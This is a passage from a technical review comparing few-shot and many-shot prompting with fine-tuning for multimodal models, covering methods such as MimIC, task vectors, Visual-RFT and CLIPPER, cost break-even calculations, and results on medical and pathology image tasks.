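With better demonstrations, fine-tuning can need more training examples to overtake few-shot prompting. When Jiang and colleagues chose demonstrations whose images resembled the query's, IDEFICS scored 58.1 on VQAv2, 51.1 on OKVQA and 110.6 on COCO, close to its scores after LoRA fine-tuning on 8,000 examples. With Idefics2, the same selection method lowered the scores on OKVQA and COCO.

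The setup does not clearly favour either side. Jiang and colleagues limited Idefics2 to eight demonstrations because they lacked the computing power for more, which may understate what prompting can do. They used a common LoRA configuration with a rank of 16. For each trained method, they reported results from the best training epoch (one pass over the training data), which tends to make training look better.

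The result also depends on the model. On Flickr30K, another captioning benchmark, LoRA beat prompting with IDEFICS (72.8 against 63.4) but lost to it with Idefics2 (73.0 against 84.6). There is therefore no fixed number of examples at which fine-tuning becomes the better choice.

### Replacing demonstrations with vectors

Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of demonstrations without keeping them in the prompt. Their methods rely on the language model's attention heads. Each layer has several, and at every token position a head computes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. Demonstrations can affect the answer only through these heads, because no other part of the model passes information between positions. If researchers can reproduce this effect on the heads, they can remove the demonstrations.

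Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, did this without changing any weights. For question answering, their method used 500 examples in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 100 prompts, each with four demonstrations and a query, and recorded every head's output at the last token. They then averaged each head's outputs over the 100 prompts.
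2. They used another 100 examples to choose which heads to overwrite. The procedure repeatedly picked a random set of heads, replaced their outputs with the averages, and measured how probable the correct answer became. It gradually raised the chance of picking heads that helped.
3. To answer a new question, they gave the model only the query and overwrote the chosen heads with the stored averages.

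The averaged vectors can summarise far more demonstrations than fit in a prompt. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photos taken by blind people, Qwen-VL (about 7 billion weights) scored 35.2% zero-shot, 44.3% with eight demonstrations and 45.6% with the vectors. Fine-tuning on the same few hundred examples used for the vectors gave 62.0%. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, LoRA with 1,000 examples mostly did worse than prompting.

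Jiang and colleagues developed a trained version of the idea, called MimIC. It starts from an exact formula for what demonstrations do to one head. Let $q$ be the vector with which a position looks for relevant information, $D$ the demonstration tokens and $X$ the query tokens. If $\text{SA}$ is the head's output, then

$$\text{SA}(q, D \text{ and } X) = \text{SA}(q, X) + \mu\,[\text{SA}(q, D) - \text{SA}(q, X)]$$

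Here $\mu$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the demonstrations. With $\mu = 0.6$, for example, the output moves 60% of the way from what the query alone would produce towards what the demonstrations alone would produce. The demonstrations thus shift the output, and the shift depends on the query.

MimIC replaces the bracket with one trained vector per head and uses a small trained function of $q$ to estimate $\mu$. At each training step, Jiang and colleagues ran the original IDEFICS with 32 random demonstrations and a query, and the modified model with the query alone. They then adjusted the new parts to minimise

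$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda L_{\text{gt}}$$

The first term measures how far the modified model's internal states are from those of the prompted model, averaged over the layers. The second is the usual fine-tuning loss on the correct answer, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the main experiments. Because the demonstrations change at every step, the vectors learn an effect that holds across many possible prompts.

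Trained on 1,000 examples, MimIC beat prompting with random demonstrations and LoRA on all three benchmarks and both models. On IDEFICS, it scored 59.6 on VQAv2, 52.1 on OKVQA and 114.9 on COCO. It trained only 0.26 million weights, compared with LoRA's 25 million. With 200 training examples, it already beat prompting with 32 random demonstrations.

MimIC is a kind of fine-tuning, since it trains new weights on labelled answers, but it also uses the prompted model as a guide, which seems to help most when data is scarce. With 8,000 examples, LoRA beat MimIC by about 2.5 points on VQAv2 and OKVQA with Idefics2, and Jiang and colleagues suggested that imitating prompting limits how far MimIC can improve. Combining LoRA and MimIC worked better than either alone on IDEFICS with 1,000 examples, reaching 61.0 on VQAv2.

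MimIC also produced fewer mentions of objects that were not in the photo than either prompting or LoRA. On one measure of this error in captions, the rate rose from 5.9% zero-shot to 16.8% with 32 demonstrations and 17.4% with LoRA, but only to 8.5% with MimIC. MimIC's captions also covered slightly more of the objects that were in the photo.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use demonstrations. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026), the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with LoRA on 1,000 classification prompts. Each prompt showed one labelled image from each of five categories and asked for the category of a new image. They then tested the model on other datasets without further training.

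### When fine-tuning does damage

Fine-tuning on very few examples can make a model worse. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to tell apart similar kinds of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. Its average accuracy was 56.0% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 51.7% with one training image per category, 58.8% with two, 55.6% with four and 64.0% with sixteen.

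The averages hide large differences between tasks. Training on one image per category raised accuracy on aircraft from 45.9% to 65.3% but lowered accuracy on cars from 56.8% to about 30%. With sixteen images per category, accuracy on cars was 41.5%, still well below its level before training.

The same few images were much more useful with a different training method. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a simple rule scores them. Here the rule gave one point for the correct category, plus a reward for following the required format. Training then makes an answer more or less probable according to its relative score:

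$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of eight answers are correct and all follow the format, the correct ones get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. With one image per category, this method raised average accuracy to 80.3%, and with sixteen to 85.3%. The developers still give the same one-shot result in an extended version of the work, *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

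These experiments did not include few-shot prompting, so they cannot show whether it would have done better than either kind of training. They do show that when ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples gives a poor result, a model may still be able to learn more from the same examples if trained another way. The reinforcement-trained model also had to write out its reasoning before answering, which may account for part of its advantage.

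Fine-tuning can also improve one task at the expense of others, which researchers call forgetting. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on VizWiz, its accuracy on OKVQA fell from 58.6% to 25.1%. (The model is Qwen-VL in their table but ViLA-1.5 in their text.) The task vectors scored 62.0% on OKVQA, but that figure matches the result for vectors built from OKVQA examples, so it is not a fair measure of how much less the vectors interfere with other tasks.

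*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) tested forgetting on a larger scale by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on five tasks in sequence and checking it on eight other benchmarks after each. In one configuration, the average score on those benchmarks started at 77.9 and fell to 13.1 after the second task, counting objects, with scores of zero on several benchmarks. The average then recovered to 67.6 after the fourth task, reading text in images.

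The model's accuracy on bird species fell from 93.8% after training on birds to 0% after training on counting, then returned to 91.5% without any more training on birds. This recovery suggests that the model had kept most of the underlying knowledge. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would also score above zero, so the model had probably begun to answer in the wrong form, for example with a number where the test expected a letter.

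Prompting avoids forgetting because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the demonstrations affect only the model's response to the prompt that contains them. LoRA can avoid it too, if the user removes the added matrices before using the model for something else. Forgetting therefore matters most when one fine-tuned model has to handle many kinds of request.

### Do one-shot gains show which examples are worth training on?

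Newer models may gain less from demonstrations. In *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025), researchers tried up to 32 demonstrations, but the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did best with none in most settings. This is not true of every recent model or task, since Wang and colleagues (2026) got results more favourable to prompting with larger models. Even if demonstrations do not raise a model's accuracy much, its response to them might show which examples are worth using for fine-tuning.

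An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Is One-Shot In-Context Learning Helpful for Data Selection...*, tested this idea with a method called CLIPPER. They first asked the model every question in the training set and separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong. They then used each correctly answered example as the single demonstration for five randomly chosen questions the model had got wrong. They kept the example for training if it led to at least one correct answer, or at least two in a stricter version. They combined the kept examples with all or some of the questions the model had originally got wrong.

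They tested the method with LoRA on Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion). The benchmarks were VRSBench (satellite and aerial images), ScienceQA (school science) and A-OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge). The table compares each random subset with the CLIPPER subset closest to it in size, with the number of training examples in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | All examples | Random subset | CLIPPER subset |
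|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, VRSBench | 57.9% | 69.8% (10,000) | 67.3% (5,000) | 68.8% (4,646) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ScienceQA | 81.0% | 96.3% (5,000) | 95.0% (3,500) | 96.1% (3,347) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, A-OKVQA | 77.3% | 85.8% (5,000) | 85.5% (3,500) | 87.8% (3,427) |
| Llama 3.2, VRSBench | 56.5% | 69.9% (10,000) | 67.1% (5,000) | 67.2% (4,859) |
| Llama 3.2, ScienceQA | 86.0% | 93.8% (5,000) | 91.2% (3,500) | 92.6% (3,613) |
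| Llama 3.2, A-OKVQA | 78.5% | 84.2% (5,000) | 83.0% (3,500) | 83.8% (3,431) |

CLIPPER beat random selection in all six cases, but only by 0.1 to 2.3 points, and differences of about a point may be noise. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 4,430 VRSBench examples, half of which it could already answer. In a random sample, that share would be similar, at about 56%. Yet after the same five passes over the data, the model scored 68.3%, a point more than with the random subset of 5,000.

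An and colleagues advertise a 37% reduction in training time for Llama 3.2 on ScienceQA, but the version that achieved it was 2.6 points less accurate than one trained on all the data. A version that kept more of the data saved about 24% of the time and lost 0.9 points.

An and colleagues ran a more direct test on the questions that the model first got wrong. They compared training sets made up only of questions it got right after seeing a demonstration with sets made up only of questions that no demonstration helped it get right. The first kind of set gave better results in 8 of 12 comparisons, always by less than two points, and the two kinds also differed in size. One-shot gains are therefore at best a weak guide to which examples are worth training on.

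Fine-tuning helped even when it used only questions the model could already answer. Training Qwen2.5-VL on 4,430 of these questions from VRSBench raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 66.9% in the best epoch. Training on the same number of questions it had got wrong gave 68.1%, and a mix of three-quarters known and one-quarter unknown questions gave 70.1%.

The improvement also barely carried over to a similar test. Training on all 10,000 VRSBench examples raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on that benchmark by 11.9 points, but its score on part of CHOICE, another benchmark of satellite and aerial images, stayed at 77%. Llama 3.2 gained 13.4 points on VRSBench and two on CHOICE.

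## Do hundreds of examples in the prompt close the gap?

Fine-tuning can use thousands of examples, while the prompts described so far held 32 at most. That limit came largely from the context window, the number of tokens a model can take in at once. By spring 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million, so researchers could try many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt.

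Images take up most of the space in the prompt. *MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for long prompts, counts one token for every 28×28 pixels, which fits most current models. At that rate, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 500 images of 448×448 pixels, but only about 80 of 1,120×1,120.

### Up to 2,000 demonstrations

The main early test was *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), by Jiang, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford. (This is a different Jiang from the one behind MimIC.) They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 demonstrations on 14 datasets. Ten of the datasets were for classification, two for answering questions about satellite or medical images, and two for drawing a box around an object. The images included photographs, medical scans, satellite pictures and drawings of molecules.

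For most of the classification tasks, they sampled the same number of examples from every category for both the prompt and the test set, and kept this balance as they added demonstrations. Each demonstration contained an image, the question "What is in the image above?", the list of possible categories and the correct answer. The test sets had between 100 and 940 items.

The table gives their results for the ten classification tasks. "Best" is a model's highest score on a dataset across the numbers of demonstrations tested. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for CheXpert, which uses F1, a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The slope is their measure of data efficiency, explained below.

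| Dataset | Task | GPT-4o, zero-shot → best | Slope | Gemini 1.5 Pro, zero-shot → best | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Skin diseases | 34.9 → 53.6 | 5.9 | 33.3 → 56.5 | 6.9 |
| FIVES | Eye diseases | 31.7 → 37.5 | 0.3 | 25.8 → 55.0 | 7.6 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 28.5 → 42.5 | 3.7 | 22.2 → 42.2 | 9.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue | 77.0 → 90.0 | 1.0 | 71.0 → 83.0 | 3.0 |
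| TerraIncognita | Wild animals | 29.3 → 59.3 | 20.5 | 59.6 → 66.7 | 3.5 |
| UCMerced | Land use from above | 91.0 → 98.6 | 1.2 | 91.2 → 98.6 | 4.4 |
| EuroSAT | Land cover from satellites | 55.4 → 84.2 | 19.4 | 36.2 → 74.2 | 20.6 |
| Oxford Pets | Pets | 83.1 → 94.1 | −3.7 | 85.3 → 97.4 | 4.3 |
| DTD | Textures | 39.3 → 74.5 | 4.5 | 69.9 → 83.2 | 3.9 |
| DrugOOD Assay | Whether a drug binds | 50.0 → 55.0 | 2.0 | 48.0 → 55.5 | 2.0 |

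Both models gained 17 points on average. For Gemini, much of the gain came after the first few examples. It gained 38 points on EuroSAT, 31 of them after the first ten examples, and 29 points on FIVES, 27 of them after the first 20. Flamingo had levelled off quickly beyond 32 examples, but Gemini was still improving on eight of the 14 datasets at the largest number tried.

DrugOOD Assay was the clear failure. The model sees a drawing of a molecule and predicts whether it binds to a target, so guessing gives 50% on average. The best scores were 55.0% and 55.5%. With 200 test items, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a model that guessed independently at eight different numbers of demonstrations would also get a best score of about 55% on average. The abstract describes substantial improvements over prompts with fewer than 100 examples on all the datasets, but on this one the models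 peaked at 40 and 50 examples.

The same selection effect raises the other "best" scores, though it can't explain gains of 20 or 30 points. Jiang and colleagues estimated their error bars by resampling the data rather than repeating the experiment with new demonstrations, so the results don't show how much a user's score would depend on which examples went into the prompt. The balanced sampling also creates easier conditions than most practical settings, where some categories are much rarer than others.

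GPT-4o improved less steadily than Gemini. On several datasets, its accuracy dropped sharply with the first demonstrations, then rose above its starting point as more were added. On UCMerced, Oxford Pets and DTD, it scored highest with the largest number of demonstrations. A researcher who had stopped at a few dozen would have concluded that demonstrations harm GPT-4o on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues also couldn't give GPT-4o as many demonstrations as Gemini, because it had a smaller context window and often timed out.

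They also tested two models with openly available weights, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion weights) and InternLM-XComposer2.5. Neither benefited from the demonstrations on classification, question answering or object localisation.

### How much does each tenfold increase add?

On most datasets, Gemini's scores rose roughly in a straight line when Jiang and colleagues plotted them against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. In such a pattern, going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. They summarised it by fitting

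$$s(N) = s_0 + b\,\log_{10}(N+1)$$

where $s(N)$ is the score with $N$ demonstrations and $s_0$ is the zero-shot score. The "+1" makes the logarithm zero when there are no demonstrations, so the line has to start at the zero-shot score. The slope $b$ is the data efficiency, or roughly the number of points that each tenfold increase in examples adds.

The slope is a poor guide to what a user can expect. For Gemini on EuroSAT it is 20.6, and $\log_{10}(1{,}001)$ is almost exactly 3, so the line predicts a score of about 98% with 1,000 examples:

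$$36.2 + 20.6 \times 3.0 \approx 98$$

Gemini's best score was 74.2%, reached at that number of examples. A straight line from the zero-shot score to this result would have a slope of only 12.6. Extrapolating to 10,000 examples would make even less sense, since the predicted accuracy would be above 100%.

The EuroSAT slope is also hard to reproduce from the published scores. A least-squares line through a fixed starting point has the slope

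$$b = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,(s_i - s_0)}{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad x_i = \log_{10}(N_i+1)$$

This is an average of the slopes from the starting point to each result, with more weight on results that used more examples. The slope is about 6.6 at ten examples and 12.6 at 1,000. Because no score was more than 38 points above the zero-shot score, only results with fewer than about 70 examples could have given a slope above 20.6, and those carry little weight. Jiang and colleagues may have counted examples per category here, which would give slopes of about 23 and 19 at the two ends, with 20.6 in between. But that doesn't fit their numbers for HAM10000, so it is safer to treat the slopes as a rough ranking than as measurements.

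Slope can also mislead when the curve is V-shaped. GPT-4o gained 11 points on Oxford Pets at its best, yet its slope is −3.7 because the low scores in the middle of the curve pull the fitted line down. On DTD it gained 35 points with a slope of only 4.5. A comparison of GPT-4o and Gemini by slope therefore depends as much on how smoothly each model improves as on how many points it gains.

### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

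Jiang and colleagues measured how far many-shot prompting improves on zero-shot and few-shot prompting. They did not fine-tune any model, and their results table has no fine-tuned scores from other work. They suggest that many-shot prompting "may remove the need for fine-tuning", but add that how the two compare in accuracy and data efficiency remains to be seen. The 38-point gain on EuroSAT may close most of the gap to fine-tuning or only a small part of it, depending on what the same model would score after training on the same 1,000 images.

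Indirect evidence from smaller open models favours fine-tuning. In a VizWiz test by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen-VL on a few hundred examples worked far better than condensing them into task vectors. But the vectors only approximate a long prompt, and Qwen-VL is much weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five of the 14 datasets cover medical imaging, through either classification or questions about scans. Specialist models are the more demanding comparison there, and a score of 56.5% on skin diseases leaves plenty of room for improvement.

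### Have open models caught up?

Newer open models learn from long prompts, although the smaller ones often fail. In MMLongBench, Wang and colleagues tested 46 models on classifying cars, food, scenes and species. They replaced the category names with numbers, so that a model had to learn from the prompt which number stood for which category. The longest prompts held about 500 images, ten from each of 50 categories, so guessing would score 2%.

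| Model | Weights available? | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 99.5% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 99.0% | 96.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Yes | 98.5% | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | Yes | 98.0% | 93.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 95.6% | 78.5% | 46.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | Yes | 94.5% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The number of categories rose from 5 in the shortest prompts to 50 in the longest, so the falling scores don't mean that more demonstrations did harm. In the last column, one open model scores 80.8% where guessing would score 2%, so it clearly used its demonstrations, unlike the two open models in the Stanford study. It still trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points, and the small open models trail by much more.

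Part of the gap probably comes from training on shorter sequences. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was built for 32,000 tokens. The longest prompts were four times that length. Further training on questions about long documents raised the model's average score on such questions from 50.6% to 57.7%. The paper also lists several newer open and closed models that accept 128,000 tokens or more.

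Model size and training data also matter. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models of several sizes on text and images together and tested them on 21 benchmarks. Demonstrations made little difference to small models at any stage of training. In larger models, few-shot prompting gradually came to outperform zero-shot prompting, and the largest model improved consistently with more demonstrations. This may explain why an 11-billion-weight model from 2024 gained nothing.

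More recent open models of about 30 billion parameters gain a good deal from short prompts. In Wang and colleagues' study of training priors, 16 demonstrations raised the average accuracy of all five model families, by 9.7 points (Qwen3-VL) to 30.3 points (Qwen3.5). The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. In *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026), the open Qwen3-VL-30B nearly caught up with the closed models on a test with invented category names. Its accuracy rose from 19.5%, about chance, to 98.5% with four examples per category, while GPT-4.1 reached 100% with two. Both models used a method that retrieves suitable examples, and the prompts were far shorter than Gemini's in 2024.

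Other results are much less encouraging. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested 11 open models on photos from four categories. Eight of the models became less accurate as demonstrations were added. Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of the photos correctly with no demonstrations, 43% with one and 38% with 64. It still gave valid category names, but often repeated the label of the last demonstration. Zong and colleagues had also seen performance on VL-ICL Bench fall with more shots. Unlike GPT-4o's V-shaped curves, these did not climb back above their starting point.

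The split isn't between open and closed models. In Rostami's tests, the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations before partly recovering. That drop is far too large to be noise, even in a single run on at most 40 photos, but it may partly reflect the form of the answers. Rostami noticed that the closed models tended to answer at length, and describes a stricter prompt for one-word answers only in the tests with made-up labels. In those tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved as demonstrations were added.

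A small amount of training can fix the problem in open models. Rostami trained a LoRA adapter in the connecting network and the earlier layers of the language model, using prompts with eight demonstrations and arbitrary labels. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on an artificial task with shapes rose from 39% to 91%. Accuracy also improved on photos and clothing, neither of which was in the training data. An adapter of the same size in the last layers did not help.

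The open models of 2026 have therefore narrowed the gap, at least with up to a few dozen demonstrations. For prompts with several hundred, the most direct evidence is still MMLongBench (2025), where the best closed models were clearly ahead.

### Asking fifty questions at once

Long prompts are slow and expensive, so Jiang and colleagues tried putting up to 50 test questions after the same set of demonstrations. They also batched questions this way for their main results. Gemini's accuracy barely fell and sometimes improved. On every dataset except CheXpert and EuroSAT, one of the three largest batch sizes worked best.

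Batching also helped when the prompt contained no demonstrations at all. To find out why, they rebuilt the effect in stages on two datasets:

| Added to a single question | TerraIncognita | UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| 49 unlabelled images from one category | +3.0 points | −2.6 points |
| 49 unlabelled images from all categories | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| The same images with the model's own guesses as labels | +12.0 | +7.2 |

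The setup in the last row nearly matches the effect of asking 50 questions together, and it needs no human labels. Some of the benefit of a long prompt may therefore come from showing the model what kinds of image to expect, rather than from the correct answers. A "zero-shot" score also depends on whether the model saw one question or fifty, so it is a less fixed baseline than it looks.

### When does fine-tuning become cheaper?

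A user pays for a fine-tuning run once but pays for the demonstrations with every prompt. In the Stanford study, one TerraIncognita question with 810 demonstrations took 35 seconds and cost $1.84, compared with two seconds and less than half a cent for a question with none. At the 2024 price of $7 per million tokens, $1.84 pays for about 263,000 tokens, or 324 per demonstration. With 50 questions in each prompt, the cost fell to about 4 cents per question. (The reported saving on HAM10000 is smaller and fits ten questions per prompt, not the stated 50.)

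Prices have fallen a lot since then. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026, so the same prompt would cost about $0.20 if the newer model uses a similar number of tokens per image. Requests that can wait cost half as much. Users can also cache the demonstrations so that the model doesn't process them afresh each time, which lowers the cost of the prompt to about 2 cents per question, plus 13 cents an hour for storage.

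If $F$ is the cost of fine-tuning, $c_p$ the cost of a question with demonstrations and $c_f$ the cost of a question to the fine-tuned model, the two methods cost the same after

$$Q = \frac{F}{c_p - c_f}$$

questions. The table assumes that fine-tuning costs $100 and that the fine-tuned model charges the same price per token as the original. Both methods use the same labelled examples, so the cost of labelling cancels out.

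| How the user pays for 810 demonstrations | Extra cost per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro at the 2024 price | $1.84 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, full price | $0.20 | 510 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, half price for requests that can wait | $0.10 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, cached, at 100 questions an hour | $0.021 | 4,800 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, full price, 50 questions per prompt | $0.004 | 25,000 |

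The break-even point is proportional to the cost of training. The $100 covers several attempts to find good settings, and a single run on a small model can cost much less. Rostami's adapters each took under an hour to train on one graphics card. If a run cost $5, prompting at full price would become more expensive than fine-tuning after about 25 questions. Google's prices for Gemini 3.7 Flash will double in January 2027, which will halve the break-even points in the last four rows. Fine-tuning also breaks even sooner when the alternative is prompting a larger model, since the same prompt costs about $1.05 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

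Published break-even points can be far higher when they include labelling. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) compares a trained object detector with zero-shot GPT-4 queries at one cent per image. It puts the break-even point at about 1.2 million images, which corresponds to roughly $12,000 for labelling and training. Unlike zero-shot queries, a prompt with 810 demonstrations needs 810 labels.

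Running the fine-tuned model can cost more than training it. Someone who fine-tunes an open model may have to rent a graphics card around the clock, at perhaps $2 an hour, even when no questions arrive. Storing the long prompt costs 13 cents an hour, and the $1.87 difference would cover about 95 questions an hour at the cached price. Below that rate, the long prompt is cheaper even if training was free.

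## Can prompting replace a specialist model in medicine, inspection or object detection?

In a hospital or a factory, the alternative to prompting is often a specialist model, which has traditionally needed thousands of labelled images. These are hard to get when only a pathologist or a weld inspector can label them. A general model that could do the same job from a few examples would be very useful.

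In 2023, *How Do Large Multimodal Models Really Fare in Classical Vision Few-Shot Challenges?* compared multimodal models with dedicated vision models on few-shot classification, in which a system sees, for example, five labelled images from each of five categories and then classifies a new one. With careful calibration, multimodal models beat dedicated vision models on complex scenes that are easy to describe in words, but they could do badly on more abstract images. Tissue samples, X-rays of welds and aerial photographs are probably harder still, because they are rarer on the web than everyday scenes.

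### Cancer slides

*In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein et al., 2024) is often cited for reporting that prompting can match or even beat specialist networks. The researchers gave GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, small patches of stained tissue and asked it to distinguish two kinds of colon polyp (the MHIST dataset) and to detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue (PatchCamelyon). The prompt included up to ten labelled examples of each category. To choose them, the researchers used Phikon, an image encoder trained on pathology slides, to find the examples in each category that most resembled the test image.

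For comparison, Ferber and colleagues trained four small networks, already pretrained on ordinary photographs, afresh for each test image on the same examples as in GPT-4V's prompt.

| | MHIST (60 test images) | PatchCamelyon (60 test images) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, no examples | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4V, 20 random examples | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4V, 20 similar examples | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Best small network, trained on the same similar examples | 80.0% | 81.7% |

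GPT-4V leads by two images on MHIST and four on PatchCamelyon, so it is safer to call the result a tie. The researchers also refined their prompts on labelled images, adding hints about GPT-4V's common mistakes on a dataset, but trained all the small networks with the same fixed settings.

GPT-4V no longer ties with the specialist model when the specialist can use the whole training set. Phikon alone scored about 93% on MHIST by comparing each test image with its nearest neighbours in the full training data. The gap was also large on CRC100K, a dataset with eight types of tissue from colorectal cancer. On 120 test images, GPT-4V with 40 examples scored 18 points below the best result from Phikon and 19 points below the best from UNI, another pathology encoder. A laboratory would need both Phikon and a pool of labelled images to use this prompting method, and with those it could get better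 results without GPT-4V.

Ferber and colleagues also compared their scores with published ones for Virchow, a large pathology model, which reached 82.7% on MHIST and 92.7% on PatchCamelyon. They acknowledge that their MHIST test was probably easier, because they used only images on which all the pathologists agreed.

Other studies of tissue slides found similar results. *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* reports that Ono and colleagues raised GPT-4V's accuracy on neurodegenerative disease from about 40% to about 90% with 20 examples, matching a small network that needed 100 labelled images. It also warns that such datasets are unusually uniform in staining, patch size and resolution, which real slides may not be. Newer models still have trouble with slides without examples. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*,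 six general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 69.4% on 58 breast tissue images, where always giving the more common answer would score 55.2%.

### Other medical images

The best recent results come from methods that choose the examples for each case. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on a laptop, using CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, to retrieve the examples. Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion weights scored 87.2% on 250 wound photos in ten categories, with 1,219 labelled photos to draw from. It scored 67.8% on 90 photos in nine categories from a second collection, with 470 labelled photos to draw from. Most of the benefit came from the first eight to ten examples.

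Martvel and colleagues also predicted the answer directly from a vote among the retrieved examples, weighted by similarity. The larger language models beat this vote, so they did more than repeat the most common label in the prompt. Together with the Phikon result, this suggests that a general model adds something to a general-purpose encoder but little to one trained for the field. This is an inference from two studies that used different images and models.

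Some groups report that prompting can match or come close to fully trained systems. In *Synergizing Discriminative Exemplars and Self-Refined Experience for MLLM-based In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined selected examples with notes that the model wrote about its own experience on the task. They report results comparable to those of fully supervised vision models across the 12 datasets of MedMNIST 2D, a standard collection of medical images. According to Martvel and colleagues, Ayhan and colleagues got Gemini 1.5 Pro to detect diabetic eye disease nearly as well as a supervised algorithm. But Martvel and colleagues also cite work by Shrestha and colleagues on MHIST, PatchCamelyon and a skin dataset, in which examples helped consistently but fully fine-tuned systems remained a strong upper limit.

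*SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on less uniform tasks. Eleven medical experts wrote 111 problems, each with a question about an image and at least two worked examples meant to teach the task. About three-quarters require a free-form answer. With the examples, the scores of 15 models rose by 8 points on average, as judged by a language model. GPT-4o did best, going from 32.6% to 49.9%. Seven of the 15 models scored below a baseline that copied the answer from a random example (27.9%). Models trained for medicine did no better than general ones of similar size.

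Clinicians who rated the same answers were often stricter, giving GPT-4o 43.2% with examples. When the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision was given examples, the judge model's scores rose from 31.8% to 40.7%, while the clinicians' ratings fell from 36.9% to 33.3%. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the judge accepted answers that copied the style of the examples without being clinically adequate. They did not test a specialist model trained for the task, so SMMILE shows how much examples help, but not how far the prompted models are from such a specialist.

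Examples can also make a model worse at medical diagnosis. In *Optimizing a Multimodal Large Language Model for Ultrasound-Based Thyroid Nodule Malignancy Classification*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o ten textbook examples of thyroid nodules and tested it on 80 ultrasound images. The examples lowered its AUC from 0.704 to 0.647. AUC is the probability that the model rates a random malignant nodule as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The drop was not statistically significant, but with the examples the model missed 16 of 28 cancers, compared with 9 without them.

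GPT-4o did well only after Li and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 40 images. In 84 difficult cases, it then found 72.1% of the cancers, compared with 74.4% for a panel of three endocrinologists, and raised fewer false alarms. The fine-tuned model's AUC fell from 0.866 on the 80 hand-picked images to 0.689 on 1,000 unfiltered images from another dataset. Most of the prompting studies described here used test sets of 250 images or fewer, and some filtered the images, so their scores may also be too optimistic.

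Naming a specific heart condition from an electrocardiogram was even harder. In *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics*, GPT-4o scored 28% with no examples, 31% with six, and 41% with six examples and written guidance, on test sets of 54 to 60 images.

A general model with medical training is another alternative to prompting. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, whose 4-billion-parameter version beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on several chest X-ray tests with no examples. On CheXpert, for example, its F1 score was 48.1, against Gemini's 37.0. MedGemma's developers note that a classifier trained for one task might do better.

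### Drawing boxes around objects

In object detection, the model has to find every object of the listed classes and draw a box around each. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. The measure of overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}$$

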